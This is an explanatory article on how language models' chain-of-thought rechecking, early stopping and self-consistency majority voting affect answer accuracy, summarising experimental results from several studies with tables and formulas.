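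An early answer can still be informative about the candidates. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model trained to forecast events. On 67% of the questions, the answer it was forced to give before any reasoning matched the one it gave most often after reasoning freely. On two sets of later questions, the figures were 64% and 56%. Reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the candidate already ahead, as it did on about two thirds of the questions. It raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test.

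This is roughly what we would expect if the model were comparing candidates, with several answers available at the start and one becoming a firmer choice as the model reasons. But as with the planted hints, the probabilities would change in the same way if the model argued only for the answer it already favoured.

### What rechecking changes

Reasoning models often state an answer in their chain of thought, then go back over the problem before giving a final reply. This rechecking looks more like a deliberate test of a candidate answer than anything else a model writes.

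Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often such rechecks change the answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models to competition-style maths problems from five problem sets. Another language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and the researchers treated the text between one candidate and the next as a recheck. More than 90% of rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

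These figures may understate the value of rechecking, because a good check should leave a correct answer alone. R1's first answer was right 89.1% of the time, so even a perfect check would have kept about nine answers in ten. Models also restate the same answer many times, and each repetition counts as another recheck that changed nothing. Mistral's Magistral Small stated an answer 9.3 times per response on the easiest set of problems.

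A more telling figure is the share of wrong first answers that rechecking put right. The published accuracies are enough to calculate a net version of it:

$$\text{net share corrected} = \frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{first accuracy}}{100\% - \text{first accuracy}}$$

The numerator is the number of answers that rechecking corrected minus the number it changed from right to wrong, so rechecking corrected at least this share of the wrong answers. In the table below, Math500 is the easiest set, and AIME 2025 is a competition for strong school students.

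| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Net share corrected, all five sets | Math500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 3% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 9% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 10% |
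| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | 2% |

Rechecking therefore removed a substantial share of the errors on easy problems and very few on hard ones. The Math500 figures are fragile because only about 24 of R1's 500 first answers were wrong, and a net 16 of them became right. Some of these may not have been real corrections. If an intermediate number was mistakenly marked as the first answer, the real answer would look like a correction. People who checked the marking of candidate answers agreed with about 94% of it.

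The models also rechecked more where there was less need for it. R1 stated an average of 6.3 candidate answers per response on Math500 and 3.0 on the harder AIME 2025. The opposite pattern would make more sense if rechecking were meant to test doubtful answers.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which also covers checks of intermediate results, 85% to 95% of rechecks similarly only confirmed the earlier reasoning. This figure has the same problem as Kang and colleagues' because many of the confirmed steps were already correct. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked directly at failed answers and found that, after stating an answer, R1 corrected only five failed ones, all through formatting changes. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none of its wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong.

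A stated answer can strongly influence what a model writes next. Garcia gave models a chain of correct steps followed by a wrong answer, then asked for the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 repeated the wrong answer every time. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in only 1%. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen worked from chains it had written itself, it still followed the planted wrong answer 69% of the time. These models had to reply immediately, so the experiment does not measure rechecking, but it may help explain why small models so rarely overturn an answer they have stated.

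The same effect complicates experiments that introduce errors into written reasoning to find out which steps matter. With the smallest Qwen model, errors in the last third of a chain cut accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the line stating the answer, the same kind of errors cut accuracy by only 4 points. Much of the apparent importance of the last steps came from the model copying the answer.

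### Where the useful corrections happen

Kang and colleagues count rechecks only after a model first states an answer. On AIME 2025, R1 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before that point and 3,558 after it. It could have tried several approaches and abandoned most of them before stating an answer, and none of this would count as a recheck. The low rate of correction afterwards therefore doesn't show how many alternatives the model weighed beforehand.

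There is some evidence that earlier corrections are better. *FoE* ("Forest of Errors", 2026) divides a chain of thought into a first solution and later ones. In the first solution, 67.1% of the classified responses to an error were true corrections and 32.4% were fake ones. In later solutions, true correction was no longer the most common outcome. Self-reflection removed only a very limited part of the errors that built up over the whole chain.

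Kang and colleagues also found that training on chains with more rechecking mainly improved models' first answers. They trained two ordinary models on chains cut off after the first, second or later statement of the answer, with the same number of tokens in every training set. Models trained on chains with six statements of the answer scored about 4 points higher than those trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and rechecking for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer chains contained a greater variety of approaches to each problem.

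They also tried to teach correction directly, by varying the share of training examples in which a recheck fixed a mistake. Raising that share from 0% to 100% made no consistent difference. After a trained model gave a wrong answer, the chance that its next candidate would be right stayed between about 4% and 6%.

Reinforcement learning also improved first answers more than rechecking. In two other models, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of rechecking grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. This would fit with the training having taught the models to find a better candidate, either by comparing more candidates early on or by solving problems more reliably. It did not teach them much about rejecting a bad candidate later.

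### Rechecking against a set of rules

Mathematics problems have one right answer, so a correction is easy to recognise. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) instead chose a task with strict rules and many possible answers. They asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test.

In a well-known item from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and could not copy an existing item from the test.

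In each session, the model wrote four items. It then learned which had failed, explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, so the models replaced about 27% of their failed items with valid ones. They did much better when they could adapt existing trick questions than when they had to invent new ones.

When a second attempt failed, the new item broke the same kind of rule as the first in 85.4% of cases, compared with the 74.7% expected if the failures had been drawn at random from the usual mix. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads after writing that it was widely shared but not part of the test, although it is one of the standard items. On its second attempt, the model gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

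Asking the models to replace the failed items, without advice, worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice they wrote for themselves. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from trying again rather than from diagnosing the fault. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. The results are somewhat uncertain because three language models judged the items, and they agreed only moderately with human judges.

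The models had more help here than in an ordinary chain of thought, because someone else had already identified the failures. A model that checked each new candidate against the stated rules should have avoided repeating the fault it had just described.

### Stopping when the answer looks stable

If most rechecks change nothing, a developer could save computing time by stopping a model once its answer seems stable. One common method makes the model give an answer at regular intervals and ends the reasoning when several answers in a row match.

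Mo and colleagues took 1,500 responses to Math500 problems from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and forced an answer every 64 tokens. The first answer the model gave three times in a row without signs of hesitation was correct only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for its answer after it finished reasoning. On one problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

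Such reversals were common. In 736 of the 1,500 responses, the forced answers agreed at some point on an answer that the model later dropped, and 84.2% of those responses ended with the right answer. This is compatible with the finding that models rarely overturn a stated answer, because Kang and colleagues counted answers that the models volunteered, often after thousands of tokens. Many of the forced answers came before the model had finished its first attempt. Together, the results suggest that models mostly change their answers before first stating one.

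Waiting for more agreement helped only up to a point. Across all the models and problems used to develop the rules, requiring twelve matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of the stops still fell on an answer that the model would have abandoned. There were 216 of these stops:

- In 155, the model would have gone on to correct a wrong answer.
- In 45, it would have exchanged one wrong answer for another.
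- In 16, it would have abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

The lost reasoning was therefore far more likely to help than to harm. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule, and none met any of the three standards set in advance. The strictest standard required saving at least 10% of the tokens while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy. A different method, which waits for a natural break in the reasoning and measures the model's confidence in a trial answer, saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy.

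Repeated agreement within one chain is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because each forced answer depends on nearly the same text as the one before it. An early mistake can therefore affect every later answer. Separately drawn samples don't share their earlier reasoning, but they come from the same model and can repeat its biases.

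## Self-consistency decoding

Self-consistency decoding samples several responses from a model and selects the most common final answer. The model writes each response without seeing the others, and an outside program compares the final answers by counting them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a replacement for greedy decoding.

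### From many chains to one answer

The original procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model a few solved problems with their reasoning written out (eight for arithmetic), followed by the new question.
2. Draw a number of samples, 40 in the main experiments, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample, usually whatever follows the words "The answer is".
4. Count the answers and return the most common one.

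One test question describes a 60-mile bike trip with stops 20 miles from the start and 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops were. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, leaving out the last 15 miles. One sample calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem can usually be solved in several ways that all give its one correct answer, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree.

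The program compares only the final answers, so answers can agree even when the reasoning behind them contains errors. For example, when asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM answered yes with greedy decoding. Two samples correctly answered no, but one of them gave slightly wrong population figures for the Albanys in Georgia and New York.

### Adding up the probability of an answer

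The probability of an answer is the total over all the chains of thought that lead to it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is an answer and $r$ is a chain of thought that leads to it. Suppose the most likely chain has a probability of 0.15 and ends in answer A. Three other chains, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, end in answer B. Greedy decoding may well follow the most likely chain and return A, but B has a total probability of 0.33. If the remaining 0.52 is spread thinly over other answers, B is the most probable answer even though each chain leading to it is less probable than the one leading to A.

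Nobody can list every chain a model might write, so the program estimates the sum by sampling. With $m$ samples whose final answers are $a_1, \dots, a_m$, it returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts votes. In the example, 100 samples would contain about 33 votes for B and 15 for A. As *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) points out, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows, so a large enough vote returns the answer with the highest total probability.

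Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole response. With this method, PaLM scored 59.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, against 74.4% with a plain count. A likely response already turns up more often among the samples, so multiplying by its probability counts the same advantage twice. Weighting by the average probability per token instead gave 74.1%, because the averages were so similar that the weights hardly mattered. They concluded that the model's probabilities did not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. Agreement between samples therefore provided information that the probability of a single response did not.

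### When a vote beats a single sample

With only two possible answers, a vote magnifies whichever tendency the model already has. Suppose each of five independent samples is correct with probability $p$. The vote is right if at least three of them are, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so accuracy rises from 60% to 68.3%. If $p$ is 0.4, accuracy falls from 40% to 31.7%. This is the arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives the general version: accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added, provided each is right more than half the time.

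The calculation applies to one question at a time. A model that scores 60% on a whole test might get the same 60% of questions right in every sample, in which case voting would not change its score.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If it gets 40% and four wrong answers get 20%, 15%, 15% and 10%, it wins. If all the wrong samples agree, it loses 40% to 60%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that yes-or-no questions lack this advantage because every wrong vote goes to the only other answer.

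In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 500 mathematics problems, using 256 sampled answers to each from a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. The correct answer had a probability above 50% on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. Voting picks the most common answer, so more than half of the problems it could get right were ones that the model usually got wrong in a single sample.

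Majority voting may not improve accuracy even when there are many possible answers, because the correct one can also receive few votes. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* reports a test in which 20 voters diagnosed 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diseases. Their majority vote beat the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a vote over 40 samples, averaging the results of ten runs. The models date from 2022 or earlier, before developers trained models specifically to reason at length. Each cell below shows the accuracy with greedy decoding, then with voting.

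| Task | UL2, 20 billion parameters | LaMDA, 137 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 4.1%, 7.3% | 17.1%, 27.7% | 56.5%, 74.4% | 60.1%, 78.0% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 23.6%, 26.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% | 35.8%, 48.3% | 39.8%, 52.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 53.3%, 54.9% | 65.4%, 67.8% | 75.3%, 81.6% | 73.4%, 79.8% |
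| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 42.9%, 49.5% | 55.1%, 59.8% | 85.2%, 88.7% | 83.6%, 87.5% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0%, 0% | 8.2%, 8.2% | 65.8%, 70.8% | 70.4%, 73.4% |

The larger models gained about 18 points on word problems, where an answer can be any number, and about six on yes-or-no questions. This fits the idea that scattered errors help the correct answer win the vote, although the tasks differ in other ways. In the last row, UL2 never solved the letter task with greedy decoding, and voting did not help because it can only return an answer that appears among the samples.

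Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. On the algebra problems, UL2 got 19.7% right with one random sample, 24.9% with a vote over five and 26.7% with a vote over 20. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with five or ten to limit the computation, which grows with every sample.

They also tested methods that look for a more probable response instead of a more common answer. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete one. On the same algebra problems, UL2's accuracy fell from 23.6% when the search kept one text to 19.3% with five and 15.0% with 20. On a set of arithmetic problems, however, a search with five texts did slightly better than greedy decoding. With an early version of GPT-3, choosing the most probable of many complete samples improved accuracy, but by much less than voting did.

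Sampling different lines of reasoning from one prompt improved accuracy more than varying the prompt did. A vote over 40 sampled answers raised LaMDA's accuracy on word problems from 17.1% to 27.7%. A vote over 40 greedy answers, each from a prompt with the solved examples in a different order, raised it from the same baseline to only 19.2%.

Wang and colleagues took these results to support their hypothesis that correct reasoning processes agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones. They also found that accuracy was highly correlated with the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and proposed using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

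### What the gain implies about a single response

Voting across a model's chains of thought can improve on its greedy response only when the two give different answers. Voting raised PaLM's score on word problems by 18 points, so its greedy response often missed the answer that most of its chains of thought supported.

The gain from voting does not show that the model itself compares answers. No sample has access to another, and the program that counts the answers could count answers from any source in the same way. Despite the name "self-consistency", voting still selects for plausibility. It returns the answer that is most plausible overall instead of the one at the end of a single plausible text, and it does not check that answer against the model's other claims. If seven samples out of ten name Lindbergh as the first to fly the Atlantic non-stop, the vote returns Lindbergh, even if the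 model would date Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight eight years before his.

Voting still improves accuracy on difficult problems when models reason at length. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of a single sample and the level at which voting stopped improving for several open reasoning models. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, voting raised accuracy from 33.8% to 50.0% on olympiad-level science problems, from 58.9% to 76.0% on a mathematics competition from February 2026, and from 78.9% to 90.0% on AIME 2025. The baseline was a random sample rather than greedy decoding, so some of the gain may come from cancelling out randomness in sampling.

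Self-consistency can add little accuracy on easy problems. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, where a single response was already right 98% of the time. Taking fifteen samples and having a second model choose the most consistent answer, rather than simply counting answers, raised this to 99.6% for roughly 15 times the tokens. Loo considers such gains hard to justify. This one removed four out of every five remaining errors, but that amounts to only a handful of problems. A small gain is also weak evidence about how the model reaches its answers. Its samples might agree because it weighs alternatives well within each one, or because it has a single reliable way to solve the problem.

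### Reasoning behind less likely first words

Sampling can miss good reasoning if the model rarely begins to write it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave models questions with no solved examples and no request to reason. In one question, the speaker has 3 apples, the father has 2 more, and the model has to give the total. The most probable first token was "5", and greedy decoding gave "5 apples", which is wrong. When the researchers made the model begin with "I" or "You" instead, it worked out that the father has 5 apples and the total is 8.

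Their method takes the ten most probable first tokens, continues greedily from each, and chooses among the ten responses. It prefers the response in which the model was most confident while writing the answer itself:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ tokens of the answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at position $t$. $\Delta$ is therefore near 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and near 0 when the top two are almost tied.

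In another question, one glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that, so 16 glasses cost $64. The most common answer among the ten responses was $60, so a vote would have selected the wrong answer. The response that began with the tenth most likely token included a calculation and reached $64 with a confidence of 0.994. Responses that gave $60 directly had confidences of about 0.03 to 0.06.

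Google's PaLM 2 Large solved 34.8% of the full set of school word problems with greedy decoding, 40.6% with an ordinary vote over ten samples, and 63.2% with the new method. On the first 100 problems, accuracy was 37% when choosing the response with the highest overall probability, 44% with greedy decoding, and 72% when choosing by confidence in the answer. The model's probabilities thus contained good evidence about which answer was right, but greedy decoding did not use that evidence because it chose the first token before any reasoning.

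These results mainly concern models without much post-training. When the prompt asked PaLM 2 to think step by step, an ordinary vote reached 85.3%, and a version of the new method that sums the confidence for each answer reached 87.0%. Wang and Zhou also found that instruction-tuned models already produce most of their reasoning after the most likely first tokens. Correct chains were harder to find when tasks required three or more steps, so the method can only uncover reasoning the model is already able to produce.

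Agreement among responses is also weaker evidence of correctness when the model answers directly, without reasoning first. Nguyen, Mekala and colleagues (2024), in *When is the consistent prediction likely to be a correct prediction?*, grouped the responses of two older open models by length, with ten responses per group for each question. The winning answer's share of the votes was about the same among short responses as among long ones, but it was correct much more often among the long ones, which were also more likely to contain step-by-step reasoning. Counting only responses of more than 60 tokens raised the accuracy of voting with the Mixtral model on word problems from 38.0% to 49.7%. Some of these longer responses still stated an answer within the first ten tokens and explained it afterwards, and those answers were correct less often than answers reached through step-by-step reasoning.

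### Newer ways of voting

Giving more weight to samples in which the model was more confident has had disappointing results. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven such methods with plain voting, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations showed a statistically significant improvement after a correction for the number of comparisons.

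Iwase and colleagues instead weight an answer by whether the model reaches it again, which they call prefix consistency. They cut each chain of thought after three quarters of its tokens and have the model write a new ending. An answer that appears in both versions gets a full vote. In the strongest form of the weighting, an answer that appears in only one version gets an eighth of a vote.

It works because correct answers survive the cut more often. On the science problems, GPT-OSS 120B repeated 66.0% of its correct answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. If a question had only two possible answers and the model repeated them at rates $r_C$ (correct) and $r_W$ (wrong), the correct answer would win a large vote whenever its share of the original samples was above

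$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

With the rates above, the threshold is about 25%, compared with 50% for an ordinary vote.

The new method's main practical benefit was that it used fewer tokens. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to come close to the best accuracy of plain voting, and 21 times fewer in the best case, even counting the tokens for the new endings. It was less useful where single samples were already nearly as accurate as a vote, and in one such case it needed more tokens than plain voting.

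A model can repeat an answer without independently confirming it. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS 120B repeated 61.7% of its wrong answers. Reasoning models often state an answer well before the end of their reasoning, so when a program keeps part of that reasoning and has the model write a new ending, the kept part may already contain the answer, and the model may simply copy it.

Ordinary voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most computer code. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) compare responses by meaning instead. They append six tokens to each response and use the model's activations at those tokens as a numerical summary. The tokens are trained to make the summaries of responses with the same answer more similar. Their method then returns the response whose summary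 is most similar to the others.

With ten samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method matched plain voting on short answers, averaging 72.3% against 72.2%. On open-ended questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful responses rose from 39.9% for a single response to 43.5%. On a set of programming tasks, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.9%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama gained only 0.8 points on the open-ended questions and nothing on the programming tasks. Comparing the responses added at most 0.9% to the running time, beyond the time needed to generate all ten. Having the model read all ten and choose one added 7% to 18%.

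Another approach changes how the samples are generated before the vote. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two additional models to guide the reasoning as it was written. One, called a verifier, estimates whether the latest step is correct. The other estimates whether the chain so far is likely to lead to the right final answer. The program accepts a proposed step with a probability based on both scores, and otherwise generates another, up to a limit of five. It builds five chains this way and takes an ordinary vote.

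The tests of the method used a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics, science, common-sense and logic questions, and the compute used per problem in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Plain vote, 25 samples | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
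| Vote weighted by the verifier, 25 samples | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Verifier-guided vote, five chains | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |

The guided vote used about as many tokens as a plain vote over 25 samples but 6.5 times as much compute, since the verifier has 7 billion parameters. It also requires training the model that predicts success. Much of the gain comes from a larger, specially trained model, so it is weak evidence of how much the small model's own responses agree.

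More samples from the same model are less effective at correcting a majority vote than programs the model writes. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took votes over 16 samples from three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the samples in 87.7%. They then collected eight more responses and replaced the winning answer if at least five agreed on a different one. This rarely happened, and never happened when they required seven to agree. They also had the model write eight programs and ran them. With a threshold of five, the programs corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned 0.7 correct ones. With six, they corrected 2.6 and overturned none.

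## When the most common answer is wrong

In Ma and Zhang's experiment, eight extra samples hardly ever overturned a wrong majority vote. Extra samples only make a vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer. When that answer is wrong, a vote can be less accurate than a single sample.

### How voting can hurt most questions and raise the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on the 198 four-option science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Two small models not specially trained for reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question about 64 times. Bahuguna then compared the accuracy of a single answer with that of a vote over 64.

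| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Average accuracy of the vote | 0.369 | 0.313 |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model gives the correct answer in 15% of samples and one wrong answer more often, so voting over many samples lowers accuracy from 15% to about 0. On the other four, it gives the correct answer in 70% of samples, and voting raises accuracy to about 100%. Average accuracy across the ten questions rises from 37% to 40%.

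Voting can also raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. If a wrong answer wins a vote over many samples, the correct answer must have had less than half of them, so accuracy can't fall by more than 50 points. With four options, the correct answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples, which raises accuracy by nearly 75 points. The largest losses in the experiment were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

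The count of harmed questions includes even small losses, and Llama's accuracy on a single sample was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting is still the better choice for anyone who cares only about the total score. But for most of these questions, the answer that agreed best with the model's other samples was more likely to be wrong than a sample picked at random.

### Why agreement and confidence did not show when to vote

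A program that could tell which questions voting helps with would vote only on those. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the number of samples perfectly for each question would add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's. It is difficult to make that choice without knowing the correct answers.

One obvious signal is agreement among samples. Bahuguna's program took eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. This used about a third fewer samples than plain voting, with almost the same accuracy, at 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than the 30.4% when fewer than half its samples agreed. Only 35 questions were in Llama's high-agreement group,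 so the reversal may be chance, but strong agreement clearly did not make its answers reliable, and Bahuguna leaves the reason open.

Another signal is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on one token at each step. This signal failed because only one token of each response was the answer, and responses averaged 602 tokens. Average entropy was 0.2232 over the whole response and 0.2237 without the answer token, so it almost entirely reflected how predictable the surrounding prose was.

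Bahuguna therefore measured confidence at the answer token, comparing the probability of the letter Qwen wrote with that of the next most likely letter. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority answer, the odds in favour of its letter were typically more than 700 million to one. The preceding reasoning had apparently settled the answer by then, and the model's confidence was equally high whichever answer it had reached.

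This confidence weakly indicated which questions the model could answer. Across the whole test, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones passed a high threshold. But Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong samples for the same question, which is the comparison a program needs to choose among candidate answers. The result covers one small model. In larger reasoning models, prefix consistency, which has the model rewrite the end of its reasoning, did distinguish right from wrong samples for the same question.

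### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan and colleagues counted these self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

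Methods that look for disagreement among a model's samples fail to detect these errors. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. On science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 at separating correct answers from errors that varied, but 0.46 (chance is 0.5) at separating them from self-consistent errors. The low score follows almost directly from the definition, because the samples of a self-consistent error all agree and so have zero spread, whereas the samples for a correct answer sometimes vary.

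A probe that read the model's activations did better, scoring 0.79 on the self-consistent errors. Adding a second probe, which read another model's activations as it processed the same answer, raised the score to 0.87. The first model's activations therefore contained some evidence of these errors, even though its samples agreed with each other.

Recent, much stronger models make the same kind of error. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two families of frontier models on several altered versions of each financial question. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 77.7% of those were identical in every version, so nearly half of all errors never changed. According to Bahuguna, the models were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and they answered about nine in ten questions correctly. Consistent answers were therefore probably still mostly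 right, but a consistency check would have missed most of the mistakes.

Wrong samples could agree this often simply because, on each question, the model gives one wrong answer more often than the others. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement this explains. For each set of samples, they used the model's other attempts at the same question to estimate how often it gave each answer. They then simulated independent votes at those rates and compared the agreement in the simulated wrong votes with that in the real ones.

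For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The rest may reflect differences between attempts, since the people who collected the GPT-4.1 data wrote their own prompts.

A wrong consensus therefore mostly consists of one tempting answer that the model gives repeatedly. The most self-consistent answer, meaning the one given by the most samples, can be merely plausible, and counting samples cannot reveal this. The simulation does not explain why a model prefers such an answer. Similar text might be common in its training data, or the model might compare the candidates and misjudge them in the same way each time.

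### How reasoning concentrates errors

Reasoning models are trained differently from ordinary ones, which makes it hard to isolate how reasoning itself affects errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights. Two sizes of Qwen3 answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Adding four other models for comparison brought the total to 74,944 samples.

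Althoubi measured how alike the wrong answers were with a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that gave the wrong answer $a$. If four samples are wrong and three of them give the same answer, the index is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Equivalently, the four samples form six pairs, three of which match.

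The table gives the average index for each mode. AMC is another American school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a set of knowledge questions with ten options.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
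| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. Several of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence comes from their consistent direction. The index might have risen because reasoning models fail on fewer and harder problems, where mistakes may be more uniform. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine cases with enough problems to compare.

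Voting works less well when the wrong samples agree on the same answer, because a correct answer with fewer than half the samples can win only if the wrong samples are split among different answers. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the two Qwen3 models got fewer than half their samples right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%.

The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample and perfect accuracy, both for models that reasoned and models that did not. On problems where most samples were wrong, the vote still picked the correct answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. The lower rate with reasoning is consistent with more concentrated errors, but the difference could be due to chance.

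Weighting the votes by confidence did not significantly beat plain voting in any of 280 combinations. The two methods gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. In a formula that combined six signals, high confidence at the answer token counted in an answer's favour for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, but against it with reasoning.

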